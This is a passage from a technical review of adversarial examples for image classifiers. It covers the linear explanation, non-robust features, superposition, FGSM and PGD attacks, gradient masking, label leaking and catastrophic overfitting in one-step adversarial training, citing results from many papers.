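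Tanay and Griffin checked this with a linear classifier for 3s and 7s, trained once on 28 by 28 images and once on versions enlarged to 200 by 200, which have about 50 times as many pixels. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required perturbations with l2 norms of 4.6 and 31, respectively, but the root-mean-square change per pixel was almost the same, at 0.16 and 0.155.

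They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives the left half no weight and weights the right half evenly. Changing its output requires shifting the right half past mid-grey, which a person would also see.

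These examples show that a high-dimensional linear model is vulnerable only if the attack shifts the score by a large amount compared with the score that ordinary inputs produce. The size of that ordinary score depends on how the data line up with the weights. If the pixels varied independently, their contributions would mostly cancel, and the shift from the sign step would be much larger than the ordinary score. Copied pixels vary together, so their contributions add up just as the attacker's changes do.

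Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts towards the data. For example, suppose the first coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second stays within 0.001 of zero. A classifier with weights (1, 0) classifies the data perfectly, and an attacker needs an ε of 1 to reach its boundary. A classifier with weights (1, 10) is just as accurate, but an attacker can reach its boundary with an ε of about 0.09. The large second weight hardly affects ordinary inputs, so training for accuracy does little to remove it. In their experiments, a penalty on large weights limited this tilting.

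In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) make a different correction, which accounts for the size of the weights. Before training, programs usually give a unit with $n$ inputs random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that signals don't become too large or too small as they pass through the layers. The average weight $m$ therefore shrinks as $n$ grows, and the shift εmn grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The table continues the example with ε at 0.25.

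| Pixels | Shift if $m$ stays at 0.05 | Random noise, same $m$ | Shift if $m$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Random noise, shrinking $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 9.8 | 0.35 | 9.8 | 0.35 |
| 3,136 | 39.2 | 0.70 | 19.6 | 0.35 |
| 12,544 | 156.8 | 1.40 | 39.2 | 0.35 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the l1 norm of the input gradient follows the same $\sqrt{n}$ rule in a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers connect. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

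To test whether the rule holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the l1 norm of the gradient still grew with $\sqrt{n}$, and the networks trained on larger images were easier to attack. Training on PGD examples weakened this dependence, but it almost disappeared only when the training was strong enough to begin reducing accuracy.

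Both groups enlarged images without adding information, yet only the convolutional networks became more vulnerable. This is probably because copying pixels creates directions in which natural images never vary, such as one copy getting brighter while its neighbour gets darker. A convolutional network starts with random weights in those directions, and ordinary training does little to remove them. Tanay and Griffin's classifier keeps its weights small, so an attacker has little weight to exploit in those directions. If so, extra dimensions make a model more vulnerable when it responds to directions that the data do not constrain.

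### Random networks and trained ones

For networks with random weights, theorists have proved that a version of the linear explanation is correct. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j \cdot x)$$

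The sign of $f(x)$ gives the class, ψ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, each $a_j$ is randomly 1 or −1, and each $w_j$ is a random vector of length about 1. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$. The proof has three steps, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output $f(x)$ is at most a modest constant in size.
2. The gradient of $f$ has a length of at least a constant.
3. The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$.

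A step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of the output. The step's length relative to the input's is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 3.6% for 784 pixels if the constant is 1. The step follows the gradient itself, not its sign, because its length is measured in the l2 norm.

For ReLU networks, the proof requires more hidden units than inputs, though not exponentially many. The gradient of such a network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so the function is not smooth at very small distances. Over somewhat larger distances, these small jumps average out and the function is nearly linear. Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

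Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to random networks with any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. They also found that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes a nearly constant function and has no adversarial examples. They left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

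Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation on trained networks. Their algorithm finds every point on a line between two inputs at which a piecewise linear network changes from one linear piece to the next. They took the explanation to assume that an image and its FGSM-perturbed copy lie on the same piece, but found that the line between them crossed many. On MNIST, the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction of the same length, with a median ratio of 1.36. They concluded that the explanation's basic assumption was false.

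The number of linear pieces in a function is a poor measure of how far it departs from linearity. A function made of a thousand short segments is close to a straight line if their slopes are almost equal, while one with only two segments can have a sharp corner. The random networks studied by Bubeck and colleagues have many pieces but are nearly linear.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that their test was too strict, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients at points between it and the FGSM copy. The average difference was more than 250%. This is stronger evidence, because the theorems for random networks rely on the gradient staying almost constant, and it did not in the trained networks they tested.

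Even so, the attack can still work when the gradient changes a lot. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1) at the original image and (3.5, −1.5, 3.5, −1.5) farther along. The difference between them is 2.5 times as long as the first gradient, but the slope along the sign step is 4 in both places. Comparing the predicted and actual change in the score along the FGSM direction would be a more direct test.

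Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines through input space. These networks were not easier to fool, which is evidence against linearity itself being the cause of vulnerability. A linear function is easy to attack only if it is steep, meaning that the l1 norm of its gradient is large compared with the margin.

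Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support this reading. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about one grey level. Whichever defence a network used, the average size of its gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable it was. The result may not extend to the common limit of 8/255, which is about six times as large, because the gradient can change more over that distance.

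### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are sensitive to small changes because small patterns in the data help to predict the label. A steep gradient therefore need not be a defect of training. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

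A sum over many coordinates can be such a feature. Suppose each of 784 coordinates averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single coordinate predicts the class correctly 54% of the time. The sum of all 784 averages 78.4 or −78.4 with a standard deviation of 28, so its sign is correct 99.7% of the time. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.2 toward the other class, a fifth of its standard deviation, swaps the two averages and cuts accuracy to 0.3%. Adding up the coordinates is the most accurate rule for unaltered data, so this vulnerability doesn't come from an error in learning.

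To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They chose a target class for each training image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They made a small perturbation that caused an ordinary network to assign the image to the target class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class, although it still looked like a dog.
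4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy when the target classes were random and 43.7% when every class had a fixed target. Guessing gives 10%, and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%. Because the new network did much better than guessing, the results suggest that adversarial perturbations are more than meaningless quirks of the first network.

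The 43.7% figure, from fixed targets, is more convincing. With random targets, a small amount of information from robust features can leak into the perturbations. With fixed targets, the visible content of each image consistently points to the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would do worse on the test.

Ilyas and colleagues also explain transfer differently, proposing that models share errors because they have learned the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, whose perturbations were made for a ResNet-50 network. The designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This explanation is compatible with the 2014 results, since softmax regression could learn many of the same patterns as a maxout network.

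Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that did not transfer to other models. A new network could not learn to classify from them either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are in general, arguing that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

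### Interference inside the network

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with $n$ units has only $n$ perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others.

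On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker can make it add up by slightly activating many features that overlap with the same target. If the target overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features, activating each of those by 0.1 activates the target by 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

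Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, with one marked exception when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along the same line. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

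In ResNet18, an image network, the researchers could test whether adversarial training affects superposition but not whether superposition affects robustness, because nobody has a method for directly changing superposition in such a network. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few active features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in adversarially trained networks, which suggests that those networks had less superposition.

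FGSM fits this account less well than PGD does. In the last stage of ResNet18, unaltered images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features, FGSM examples 128 and PGD examples 351. FGSM raised the count mainly in the early layers, from 36 to 46 in the first.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and presents it as a complement to older explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to non-robust features. In its experiments on a synthetic dataset where the robust features were chosen in advance, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, which left fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. If the same happens with real images, the ResNet18 networks may have become more robust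 because they lost non-robust features, with the drop in superposition as a side effect.

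## Where a single step fails, in attack and in training

FGSM uses the gradient at the original input to choose one corner of the max-norm box. If the loss curves on the way to that corner, it can be a poor choice. An attacker can fix this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. The failure does more harm in training, because a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to make the single step fail while adversarial examples remain elsewhere in the box.

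### A loss with a peak inside the box

Suppose an input has one coordinate, ε is 0.1 and the loss at the original input is 1. For a change η between 0 and 0.1, the loss is

$$J(\eta) = 1 + 10\eta - 100\eta^2$$

The slope at the start is 10, so FGSM moves the full 0.1 to the right, where its linear approximation gives a loss of 2. The actual loss there is 1, the same as before the attack, because the step passes over a peak of 1.25 at η = 0.05. Two sign steps of 0.025 reach the peak, where the slope is zero and the attack stops.

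Suppose also that the loss to the left dips to 0.8 at η = −0.02 and then climbs to 3 at η = −0.1. The worst point in the box is now the left end, but any attack that starts at the original input and follows the slope upward goes right. If the attack starts at a random point in the box, it begins to the left of the dip 40% of the time and then climbs to 3. Five random starts would find the worst point about 92% of the time.

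If an input had only one coordinate, an attacker could test both ends of its allowed range. The box around a 784-pixel digit has $2^{784}$ corners, a 237-digit number, and FGSM tests one of them.

### Taking several smaller steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM by repeating it with a small step size, α:

1. Start from the original image.
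2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by α according to its sign.
3. Clip every pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value and within the valid range.
4. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

They used a step size α of one grey level out of 255. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps when ε is 8 and 20 when ε is 16. This lets a pixel reach the limit of ε without making the attack too slow. On ImageNet, which has many similar classes, the untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another, so a targeted version steps towards the class that the network considers least likely for the original image.

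In a later paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the same group compared the attacks on an ordinary Inception v3 network with an ε of 16 grey levels. FGSM produced an error rate of 65%, the repeated version 78% and the repeated least-likely-class version almost 100%. In the same paper, a single step towards the least likely class left accuracy at 27.2% with an ε of 8 and 29.5% with an ε of 16, so doubling the step made the attack slightly less effective. If the loss had been linear over that distance, the longer step would have done more damage.

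A single step has an advantage over repeated steps when the attacker has to use one network to fool another. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start. The figure was 46% for the repeated attack and 13% for the repeated least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the first network's weights.

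Projected gradient descent (PGD) with a random start became the standard version. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) begin at a random point in the box, take sign steps and project the input back into the box after each one. For a max-norm box, this projection clips each coordinate. They can run the attack from several starting points, and a network withstands it only if every run fails.

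The table shows the accuracy of two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples. The limit was 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale for MNIST and 8 grey levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
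| PGD, longer run from 20 random starts | 89.3% | not reported |

Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the robustness of the MNIST network by 6.3 percentage points and that of the CIFAR-10 network by 10.3. The gap matters less for an undefended network, because FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

To check whether there were worse points than PGD found, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart in the box, in almost perpendicular directions, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. Some of the damaging perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much worse points than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated ones might exist.

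Later attacks have found examples that ordinary PGD misses. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 adversarial training methods using both PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, a one-step training method called LIET reached 56.0% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 54.2% for PGD training with averaged weights. Under AutoAttack, LIET reached 50.0%, slightly below the 50.5% for PGD training.

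### Gradient masking

A defence masks the gradient when it makes the gradient a poor guide for the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It can make the loss almost flat around the input, as in the overconfident two-class model whose computed gradient is zero. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that training on one-step examples also masks the gradient, by making the loss curve sharply close to the data.

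A network can achieve a low loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can classify every point in the box correctly, or the linear approximation of its loss can fail, so that FGSM picks a harmless point. Both satisfy the training objective equally well. In the one-coordinate example, the loss rises slightly to the right of the original input, so FGSM moves right to a point with a loss of 1 and misses the loss of 3 on the left.

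Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin's group had trained on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class. They compared it with an ordinary Inception v3:

| Measurement | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| loss reached by one step, as a share of the loss reached by an iterated attack | 19% | 7% |
| cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
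| average length of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The trained network's gradient was longer than the ordinary network's, so a flat loss cannot explain why the single step failed. The gradient pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the damaging directions.

With an ε of 16/256, a one-step attack on the trained network produced an error rate of 26.6% when it used the network's own gradient and 36.3% when it used the gradient of an undefended Inception v4. An attacker who knows the network's weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so this result is a sign of masking. The trained network's gradient was also less useful for attacking other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the examples made with it, compared with 39.2% of those made with the ordinary Inception v3.

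Tramèr and colleagues also found that a single-gradient attack worked much better after a small random step, which moves the input out of the sharply curved region. As a defence, they proposed training on examples made with other, fixed networks, whose gradients training cannot distort. This improved resistance to examples made with networks not used in training, but according to Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, the defence later failed against attackers who estimated the gradient by querying the network.

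An FGSM test is therefore much more informative when the network fails it, because a wrong answer proves that the box contains an adversarial example, while a right answer shows only that the network classifies one point in the box correctly. Mądry and colleagues give an extreme case, a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with an ε of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, which is right for only about a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set.

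### The 2014 training method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced FGSM partly to make adversarial training affordable. Their method trains on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

$$\tilde J(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\,J\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

Goodfellow et al. set α, here a mixing weight, to 0.5 and did not try other values. Their method makes new FGSM examples at every training step, using the model's current weights.

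Adversarial training with an ε of 0.25 on MNIST cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same max norm made little difference. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the hardest noisy copies of an image, since most noisy copies add little to training.

The method also reduced the original network's error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Over five runs, the average error rate was 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for a network of that size without adversarial training. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, however, Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step training slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. They suggest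 that adversarial training helps mainly when a network would otherwise overfit.

When FGSM examples fooled the MNIST network, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%. Examples made with the original network's gradient fooled the new network 19.6% of the time, slightly more than the 17.9% for examples made with the new network's own gradient, which is a faint sign of masking.

A technical limitation of the method may make masking easier. The sign function's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump at zero, where it is undefined, so gradient descent treats the perturbation as fixed when it updates the weights and does not account for how the attack will change in response. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbations without this limitation, such as adding the scaled gradient, but these improved accuracy less.

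Mądry and colleagues stated the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss in the box, and the outer minimum is over weights, to make that loss small on average. FGSM training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at one corner. In experiments, this worked reasonably well at small ε, where the loss was often close to linear and FGSM found nearly the same examples as PGD. At large ε, the trained networks resisted FGSM but not PGD.

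### Logistic regression and the l1 penalty

FGSM is exact for logistic regression and lowers the margin $m$ by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, so training on FGSM examples solves the min-max problem without approximation. It minimises the average of the first expression below. The second is the usual way to discourage large weights, an l1 penalty with strength λ:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - m}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

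In the second expression, the pressure to shrink the weights is always λ. In the first, with the margin held fixed, it is $\varepsilon\,\sigma(\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1 - m)$, which is ε times the probability the model gives the wrong class after the attack. Suppose ε is 0.25 and the l1 norm of the weights is 8, so the attack lowers every margin by 2. An example with a margin of 6 then exerts a pressure of 0.0045, while one with a margin of 1 exerts 0.18. An l1 penalty with λ at 0.25 would exert 0.25 in both cases.

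Goodfellow and colleagues saw it as an advantage of adversarial training that the penalty fades once the model is confidently right. In a network with many classes, an l1 penalty also overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because it treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately. In their maxout network, adversarial training with an ε of 0.25 worked well, but an l1 penalty of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck with more than 5% error on its training data.

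Galloway and colleagues dispute that the penalty fades in practice. It fades only for confident, correct predictions, which require ε to be small compared with the distance between the classes. With an ε of 0.25 on 3s and 7s, they found that most perturbed examples were on the wrong side of the boundary for much of training. For those examples, the first expression is close to $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1 - m$, so it behaves like an ordinary l1 penalty with λ equal to ε.

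They also argue that at large ε the model could learn to prefer wrong predictions, but this does not follow from the formula. For weights of a given l1 norm, a larger margin always gives a lower loss, and a model with all its weights at zero has a loss of 0.69 on every example. More likely, the weights shrink towards zero and the model learns very little. In their experiment with an ε of 0.5, the model failed to train.

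They also compare against weight decay, which penalises large weights directly. All the FGSM results use an ε of 0.25, and the first row is for the 2014 model.

| Training for 3s and 7s | Error on unaltered digits | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.6% | 99% |
| l2 weight decay, starting from the difference between an average 3 and an average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| l1 weight decay, random start | about 4% | 43% |
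| FGSM training | about 4% | about 29% |

FGSM training gave the best result against the attack it was designed for, but Galloway and colleagues reduced that model's accuracy to chance by setting a few well-chosen pixels to full brightness. The model with l2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. Because gradient masking cannot be responsible in a linear model, the weakness comes from training against a max-norm limit and then facing an attacker with a different limit.

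### Label leaking

After Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM examples with an ε of 8 grey levels, but only 76.6% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. They called this effect label leaking.

Their explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a single step turns that label into a simple, predictable pattern. With the linear digit classifier, every 3 receives one perturbation and every 7 receives its opposite, so the perturbation alone identifies the digit. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because the perturbation always lowers its margin, but a deep network could learn to recognise it.

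The effect disappeared when the group trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the correct label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on perturbed ones at the same ε. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, whose perturbations vary more from image to image. The group therefore advised against using the correct label when testing robustness with a single step. They also re-examined the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, too few for anyone to have noticed.

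*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct label, so reading the label from a pattern cannot be the whole explanation. The paper also compares the gradients at the original and perturbed images. After one-step training, the two were slightly negatively correlated over a range of small ε. A step along the original gradient could then lower the loss, much as a step in the one-coordinate example goes past the peak and down the other side.

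Preventing label leaking did not make the networks robust. The network trained on steps towards the least likely class had 74.5% accuracy against that single-step attack at an ε of 8. Against the iterated version, a network with the same training had 3.0% accuracy, barely above the 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also fail suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, a network gains real robustness for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then loses nearly all of it, while still resisting FGSM.

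Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded one such collapse. When a ResNet18 was trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three separate runs. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Over the interval in which the network collapsed, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

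Over the same interval, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to zero. FGSM no longer found harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images. Even a short iterated attack was misleading, because robust accuracy measured with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

The collapse was less abrupt than it looked. Measured every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Of the images the network had classified robustly, about 16% failed at least 100 batches before the typical one, and those with the smallest margins tended to fail first.

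To explain why training does not repair the damage, Pan compares the current weights with a running average of recent ones. Moving in a straight line from the average to the weights after the collapse destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. The training loss therefore gives gradient descent almost no signal to move the weights back.

This suggests a simple remedy of measuring PGD accuracy after every epoch and resetting the weights to their running average if that accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added this to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. In one run, resetting at the first sign of collapse led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while resetting one epoch later led to 7.9%.

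The evidence for the remedy is still limited. Only one of the four runs needed a reset, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also failed to rescue plain FGSM training, where the running average drifted along with the weights.

### Random starts, gradient alignment and noise

Most earlier remedies changed the attack or the loss. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter revived interest in one-step training by adding a random start. Their method draws a random point in the box, computes the gradient there, takes a sign step and clips the result to the box. The random start makes the training perturbations more varied, so the network cannot rely on a distorted loss at one particular point.

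Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, also in 2020, tackled the curvature directly. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, summarise their method as training the network to keep a high value of

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x),\; \nabla_x J(x + \eta)\big)$$

where η is a random perturbation. If the gradient points the same way throughout the box, the linear approximation is accurate and one step is enough. In 2022, Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called N-FGSM, which draws the initial noise from a range wider than the box and does not clip the final perturbation. Training examples can therefore lie outside the limit that the network will face in testing.

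Pan and Yao ran each of these methods three times under the same conditions, training a ResNet-18 network for 100 epochs. The table shows the average results for CIFAR-10.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
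| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

N-FGSM gave almost the same robustness as gradient alignment in a third of the time. The random start was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points in AutoAttack accuracy across runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM. Gradient alignment became slower on the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet, where it took longer than PGD training.

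For every method, Pan and Yao kept the weights from the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images. In a run that collapses, that epoch comes before the collapse, so plain FGSM could have scored 37.3% and still collapsed later. Someone who kept the final weights could end up with almost no robustness.

Whether the remedies are needed depends heavily on the size of ε. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, quote results from de Jorge and colleagues for the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against 50-step PGD. At an ε of 2/255, plain FGSM training reached 38.2%, a random start 36.9% and N-FGSM 38.1%. At 6/255, plain FGSM fell to 0.08%, while a random start reached 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. This fits the curvature explanation, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.

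You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss. Let $f$ be the vector of raw scores and $\Delta f$ the change that the perturbation causes in it. They train on

$$J(f) + \Delta f \cdot \nabla_f J(f) + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert \Delta f \rVert_2^2$$

which is never smaller than the ordinary loss on the perturbed input. The last term discourages any large change in the scores, including one that happens not to alter the label. You and Lee report better robustness when they add this loss to existing one-step methods. However, the bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, so it gives no guarantee about worse points that a single step misses.

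### Whether the max norm makes the collapse more likely

Mehouachi and Jabari propose that the max norm is part of the reason one-step training can collapse. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks under two limits. The network collapsed with a max-norm limit of 8/255 but not with an l2 limit of 32/255, although the l2-trained network was less robust to max-norm attacks.

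The two attacks also differed in length. A sign step of 8/255 in the max norm on a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of about 1.74, which is about 14 times the l2 limit of 32/255, or about 0.125. A longer step is more likely to run into curvature whatever its direction, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the norm from that of the distance.

Their explanation concerns how evenly the gradient is spread over the coordinates. They measure this with a participation ratio:

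$$\text{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

The squared ratio of the gradient's L1 norm to its L2 norm equals the number of coordinates if all entries have the same size, and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.01), it is 1.7 out of a possible 3. A lower ratio means a wider angle between the gradient and the sign step.

In their experiments, the ratio dropped sharply as the network collapsed. A concentrated gradient may have caused the collapse, but it might also have resulted from the network learning to distort its loss near the data. Their account offers a reason why noise helps. They prove that adding random noise to a gradient probably raises the ratio if the noise is much larger than many of the small entries, whereas noise smaller than every entry tends to lower it.

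To test the idea, they kept ε at 8/255 and replaced the sign step with the $l_p$ step, which approaches the sign step as $p$ grows. Training collapsed on CIFAR-10 when $p$ rose above about 16 to 32, and on CIFAR-100 when $p$ was 16 or more. Very low values such as 2 and 4 prevented the collapse but left accuracy under PGD at only 20% to 40%. Here too, a lower $p$ means a shorter step. At this ε, the step's l2 length is at most 0.03 when $p$ is 2 and at most 1.35 when $p$ is 32. Training with sign steps shortened to match each $p$ would show how much of the benefit comes from the direction.

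No single $p$ suited every dataset, so Mehouachi and Jabari choose $p$ for each image at every training step. They use a lower $p$ when the gradient is concentrated, which turns the perturbation towards the gradient, and a higher $p$ when the gradient is evenly spread. One setting controls how far the angle between the perturbation and the gradient narrows, and they set it to 1% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

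This adaptive version did not collapse in any of their tests, including runs of 200 epochs. On ImageNet, it reached 19.8% robust accuracy at an ε of 6/255, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM. At 2/255, it reached 37.9%, about the same as plain FGSM. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it took only 2% longer than FGSM training. It reached 49.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best one-step methods, but that version also used a noisy start and an extra term in the loss, so the result cannot be attributed to the change of norm alone.

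## The argument for bounding the change in every coordinate

The sign in the fast gradient sign method comes from the max-norm limit, so the method needs a reason for choosing that limit. Goodfellow and colleagues found one in the finite precision of digital data. Their reasoning takes up only a few sentences of the 2014 paper. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Sensors and file formats record each coordinate with limited precision.
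2. A difference smaller than that precision gives no information about the class.
3. If the change in each coordinate gives no information about the class, neither does the whole perturbation.
4. The classes are well separated, so inputs this close together do not belong to different classes.

A classifier should therefore give the same answer everywhere in a max-norm box of radius ε, if ε is small enough that the sensor or the storage format would discard a change of that size.

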